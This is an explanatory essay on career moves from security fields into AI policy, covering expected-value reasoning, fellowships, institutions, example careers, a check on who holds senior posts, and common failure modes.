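An experienced security professional already has the expertise that a student would need years to build, and needs little further preparation before moving into AI policy. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon* suggests that people with some experience (roughly those aged 25 or over) spend 20 to 200 hours, or at most five weeks of full-time work, reading about AI and meeting people in the field, then apply for jobs. It allows one to three years for people at the start of their careers who can't find an entry-level job or a fellowship.

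If she stays in security and her work there is worth half a unit a year, the expected total in the example is 4.85 units. Suppose instead that she spends a full year trying to move into AI policy (a cautious assumption), has a 60% chance of success, and returns to her old work if she fails. Moving is then better as long as m is above 0.6, so it can be worthwhile even if she is somewhat less useful in AI policy than the average newcomer.

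The answer changes if her present job is already very valuable. A biosecurity official who does as much good each year as a beginner in AI policy would need an m of 1.2 to justify moving. That is still far below the 2.7 a student needs, but an official with an unusually important job may reasonably decide to stay.

Someone partway through a qualification should count only the time that remains. A doctoral student who has one year left, and would then need another year to move into AI policy, can expect 7.7 years of useful work if she finishes, compared with 8.7 if she leaves now. If her chance of getting a job is the same either way, finishing is worthwhile when the degree would make her at least 13% more useful. A first-year student still has most of her training ahead of her, so her decision is much closer to that of someone who hasn't started.

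## Making the move: routes, examples and common failures

Someone who has decided to move into AI policy can do most of the preparation while still in her security job, probably over a few months of evenings and weekends.

A specialist moving into AI policy should begin with an AI question that her old field helps to answer. New legislation raises many of these questions. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* counts 1,346 AI bills introduced across 48 states in 2026, and one draft federal law on the most advanced models, the Great American AI Act, is nearly 270 pages long. A narrow question works better than a broad topic like "AI and national security". Someone who defends hospital networks might ask what a law should require before an AI agent gets access to patient records. Someone who screens DNA orders might ask which researchers should get a biology model without its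 safety filters.

Many congressional offices haven't yet chosen an AI question to work on. Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a Washington think tank, says staff tell him that their boss "wants to do something on AI" but has given them no other direction. An office like that can use two pages on hospital records much more easily than a general offer of help.

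The next step is to learn enough about AI to discuss the question with engineers. 80,000 Hours recommends BlueDot Impact's selective AI governance course, which takes six days full time or longer alongside a job. She should also use current models regularly and try them on problems from her subject.

She should then publish something, and a blog is enough. 80,000 Hours suggests sending the link to people whose judgement she respects. If she gets no encouragement after a month or so of this, 80,000 Hours advises against doing much more research alone and suggests a fellowship or graduate programme, where she would have mentors. People who have held a security clearance may have to submit drafts to their former agency for review, so they should allow time for that.

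A published piece also gives her a reason to contact people in the offices where she might work. 80,000 Hours says that 20 to 30 informal conversations are not unusual for someone entering a new area of Washington policy work. She will learn from them who is hiring and, if she asks, what is wrong with her argument. She applies last, unless a fellowship deadline comes sooner.

### Fellowships

A fellowship pays someone to work in a policy office for a fixed period, usually with training and mentors. It suits a specialist who has never worked in government, because the office gets her expertise without finding her a permanent post.

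| US fellowship | Who it is for | Usual length | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Specialists in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies | Up to two years | Running in mid-2026 |
| TechCongress | Technologists who want to work in Congress | About a year | Running in mid-2026 |
| AAAS Science & Technology Policy | US citizens with a doctorate, or an engineering master's and three years' experience | One year, sometimes renewed | Check before applying |
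| STPI Science Policy | Recent university graduates | Two years | Check before applying |
| Presidential Innovation | Experienced technologists | One year, sometimes extended | Check before applying |
| Presidential Management | Recent holders of advanced degrees | Two years | Closed |

President Trump ordered the closure of the Presidential Management Fellowship in February 2025. 80,000 Hours still lists it among its recommendations, so a programme on that list may not be taking applicants.

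Horizon places people in Congress and federal agencies, while TechCongress places them in members' offices. Either could suit a cybersecurity engineer, and a biologist with a doctorate could also try AAAS. FAI's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship instead trains mid-career people who already work in Congress or the administration.

Transformer reports criticism that such fellowships too often have links to the technology industry. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks the fellowships do good overall, especially when they persuade technical people to stay in government, but he asks why Congress doesn't hire these people itself. An applicant should find out who pays for the fellowship and how many past fellows found permanent policy jobs.

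### Think tanks, Congress, agencies and companies

Think tanks are often the easiest place to apply from outside. Many accept people who aren't US citizens, and even junior staff can publish and meet officials. Experienced specialists can sometimes enter at a senior level. Cara LaPointe, for example, was directing strategic assessment for the US Navy before she became CSET's director of analysis, according to HSToday's *Cara LaPointe Takes on Director of Analysis Role*.

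In Congress, the best committee depends on the applicant's background. The Armed Services committees oversee military AI, the Intelligence committees deal with cyber intelligence and Chinese AI, and the House science committee oversees the institute that includes the government's AI testing centre. Committee jobs are competitive, so people commonly join a member's personal office first and move to a committee later, according to 80,000 Hours. Campaign work can also lead to a staff job if the candidate wins. The members elected in November 2026 take office in January and need staff now.

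Federal agencies have become a harder route. More than 300,000 people left the federal civilian workforce in 2025, far more than joined it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), an obvious destination for people from cybersecurity, lost about a third of its staff that year, and the government closed 18F, an in-house team of technologists. Most federal jobs also require citizenship. People with a lot of relevant experience may still be able to join an agency at a senior level.

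The AI testing centre in the Commerce Department shows how unsettled these jobs can be. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press account carried by ABC News, reports that the centre hired a director in April and fired him within days, and that his successor resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

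The White House has been taking more control of the centre. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would work under the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear political interference with its findings. Anyone offered a job there should ask who their boss will be and whether they will be able to publish.

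Britain has tried to make moves into government easier. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) is exempt from the usual civil service pay limits, and the science department has offered year-long secondments to people from industry. The secondments may not last, since UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) describes that department as scrapped. Security knowledge alone may not be enough to get a job at AISI. On a recent list of eight AISI openings, the job on the chemical and biological team was for a senior software engineer.

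AI companies pay far more than government and are closest to the technology, but outsiders may discount what company staff say. Hammond makes this point about Nvidia, which has many chip experts but also a commercial interest in the rules on chip sales. Someone who later wants to advise governments will probably face the same suspicion for having worked at a company.

### People who moved from a security field

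Jason Matheny is probably the best-known person to have gone from biosecurity to AI policy. He worked on biosecurity and public health before joining IARPA in 2009, which he directed from 2015 to 2018. He founded CSET in 2019 and became a White House adviser on technology and national security in 2021 and president of RAND in 2022. Choosing and managing research for the intelligence agencies probably helped him more in these jobs than his knowledge of disease did.

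Matheny moved from security to AI gradually, since IARPA was already funding machine learning when he ran it. His 2007 paper on reducing the risk of human extinction suggests that he was interested in very large risks long before he worked on AI, but not that he went into biosecurity in order to reach AI policy.

Vinh Nguyen describes his career in *How I Got My Career in Foreign Policy*, an interview with the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). He began building and securing computer networks in his mid-teens and joined the National Security Agency (NSA) at 18 through a scholarship programme. He worked on counterterrorism, then cybersecurity, and in 2016 joined the National Intelligence Council as its most senior cyber analyst. He later became the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer. He left government in 2025 and became CFR's senior fellow for AI.

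At the National Intelligence Council, Nguyen's job was to explain an invisible threat to officials used to thinking about ships and aircraft. That skill is just as useful for AI. He says he worked on whichever problem the country most needed to solve, and never chose cybersecurity to improve his prospects. He spent more than twenty years in government and did his first AI work inside the agency.

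Oumou Ly came to cybersecurity from policy. In LSE's *Advising on our AI future*, she recounts spending four years as an aide to Senator Charles Schumer, covering national security and technology, then earning a master's degree in government in 2019. Costly cyberattacks hit governments while she was studying and became a focus of her work. She was then a fellow at Harvard, an appointee at CISA and a member of a White House team that worked on the national cybersecurity strategy and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. She describes much of her career as explaining technology to policymakers and policy to technologists. AI was one of several technologies her White House team had to secure, so she reached AI policy without changing jobs.

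Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, founded the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. In 2023 he tested for Anthropic whether its chatbot Claude could help someone make a biological weapon, and he took his concerns to White House officials. Such a test depends on knowing which steps in making a weapon are difficult. Casagrande already had that expertise, so he didn't need to retrain for a new career.

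A move can also be temporary. Adam Beaumont was chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, before he became AISI's interim director, and he returned to GCHQ in August 2026. This kind of arrangement lets security officials try AI policy without giving up their old careers.

All of these people already had their expertise when it became useful in AI policy. Nguyen denies having had a career plan, and nothing in the other careers suggests that anyone took a security job to prepare for AI policy. Their careers are therefore weak evidence for building expertise first.

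### People who came another way

Helen Toner studied chemical engineering, worked in consulting and then in charitable grant-making, and moved to Beijing to learn about AI in China. She joined CSET when it opened in 2019. She has a master's degree in security studies from Georgetown but never had a career in a security agency. CSET made her interim executive director in September 2025, and its *Our Team* page now lists her without the word "interim".

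Jess Whittlestone studied mathematics and philosophy and earned a doctorate in behavioural science. She researched AI ethics and policy at Cambridge before leading AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that also works on biosecurity. She learned about government by advising it on AI.

Dean Ball worked at think tanks for years, mostly on subjects other than AI, before he started a newsletter on AI policy in 2024. The White House hired him as an adviser in April 2025, and he helped write the administration's AI Action Plan before leaving that August. His newsletter made him known on the subject in little more than a year, although he already knew how policy organisations work.

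Toner had an advantage that a newcomer today doesn't, because in 2019 hardly anybody in Washington worked on AI and someone who had studied it in China stood out. Ball's route is easier to copy because it depends on publishing good analysis, but many people now write about AI policy and the White House recruits very few of them.

### Who holds the senior posts

These are all success stories, so as a small check, the table starts from four senior posts and shows who held them in December 2026.

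| Post | Holder | Earlier career | Career in a security field? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of CAISSI | Arvind Raman (acting) | Engineering professor and dean | No |
| Director of AISI | Henry de Zoete | Political adviser, technology founder, prime minister's AI adviser | No |
| Executive director of CSET | Helen Toner | Consulting, grant-making, AI research | No |
| Head of the White House Super Intelligence Force | Jay Clayton | Corporate lawyer, financial regulator, federal prosecutor | Only briefly |

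Raman runs the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, and also took over the centre when its director resigned in July (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Clayton is harder to classify. He was already director of national intelligence when President Trump put him in charge of AI (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*), but his confirmation hearing for the intelligence job had been less than three months earlier, and he had spent most of his career in law and finance. He leads the force with three other officials.

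None of the four had a long career in a security field. Such a career therefore isn't necessary for a top job, but it could still help. Even if people from security fields held three in ten such posts, a random group of four postholders would include none of them about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). These four also aren't a random group, since politicians chose some of them largely for trust or loyalty.

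The result also depends on the date. In July 2026 Beaumont was still running AISI, so the count would have been one in four. CSET's first two directors, Matheny and Dewey Murdick, had both worked at IARPA. Perhaps CSET had to recruit a leader from intelligence in 2019 because AI policy had few senior people, and by 2025 it could promote from within.

The choice of which posts to count matters even more. The first director of RAND's AI security centre, Jeff Alstott, came from IARPA and the White House. Anthropic hired Tarun Chhabra from the National Security Council staff to lead its national security policy work, and OpenAI hired Katrina Mulligan, a former Pentagon official, to lead its own. Adding these three appointments would raise the share to three out of seven, even without Clayton. But a company that wants someone to deal with the Pentagon will naturally hire from it, so the higher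 figure is weak evidence about AI policy jobs in general.

A proper answer would need the number of people from each background who tried to get such jobs, including those who failed, and nobody has collected that data. It would also need to cover junior and mid-level posts, where most people in AI policy work.

### Common failures and their early signs

Some people never leave the first field. This is easy to miss because every step looks like progress: another certificate, then a promotion, then a decision to wait until a big project ends. A warning sign is having written nothing about AI and knowing nobody who works on it after a year or two. Someone taking a security job can set a date at the start for her first AI policy application, and ask for any AI work her employer has. If the employer has none and she keeps postponing the date, she is probably no longer preparing for AI policy.

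Others enter government in junior jobs and rise too slowly to have any influence, which is why 80,000 Hours advises against starting at that level. Before accepting a junior civil service job, an applicant can ask how long the last few people in the post took to get promoted. Once in the job, she should worry if a year passes and nobody has asked her to comment on a draft or join a working group. 80,000 Hours recommends volunteering for both.

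Nate Burnikell moved into AI policy as a career civil servant. According to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he worked on the British government's COVID-19 taskforce, on supply chains and on housing Ukrainian refugees. He then became head of safety in the taskforce that turned into AISI, where he is now chief strategy officer. He kept moving to whatever the government considered most urgent rather than waiting for promotion in one office.

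Another risk is being tied to one party, and a political donation can be enough to cause it. 80,000 Hours warns that someone with a record on one side is, in practice, limited to that side for many jobs. Ly's jobs with Senator Schumer and in the Biden White House gave her influence that a neutral expert might never have had, but they would be a handicap under a Republican president. Almost every job in Congress has this drawback. The label is more worrying when someone acquires it by accident, for example because all her co-authors, references and speaking invitations come from one side. People often work at a think tank or a government contractor while their party is out of power. Hammond thinks the shortage of technical talent is worst on the right, so a specialist who is comfortable working for Republicans may face less competition.

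The last common failure is to assume that AI poses the same problems as one's old field. An arms control specialist may want to count AI models as inspectors count warheads, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them and run the copy elsewhere. Chips are much easier to count. A cybersecurity engineer may expect a patch to fix a model's bad behaviour, but the behaviour comes from training, and there is usually no faulty line of code to correct.

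AI also changes quickly, so an accurate understanding of it can become outdated. 80,000 Hours compares this with the opioid laws that Congress passed in 2016 and 2018, which dealt mainly with prescriptions even though illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase in deaths. Deaths kept rising through 2022. Someone who learned about chatbots in 2023 and hasn't kept up since could make the same mistake with AI agents.

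One sign of this failure is a memo that would still make sense if "malware" or "pathogens" replaced "AI" throughout. Another is that AI engineers keep making the same correction to her drafts. She can catch the problem early by showing each draft to an engineer who works on current models and asking which parts of the comparison are wrong.
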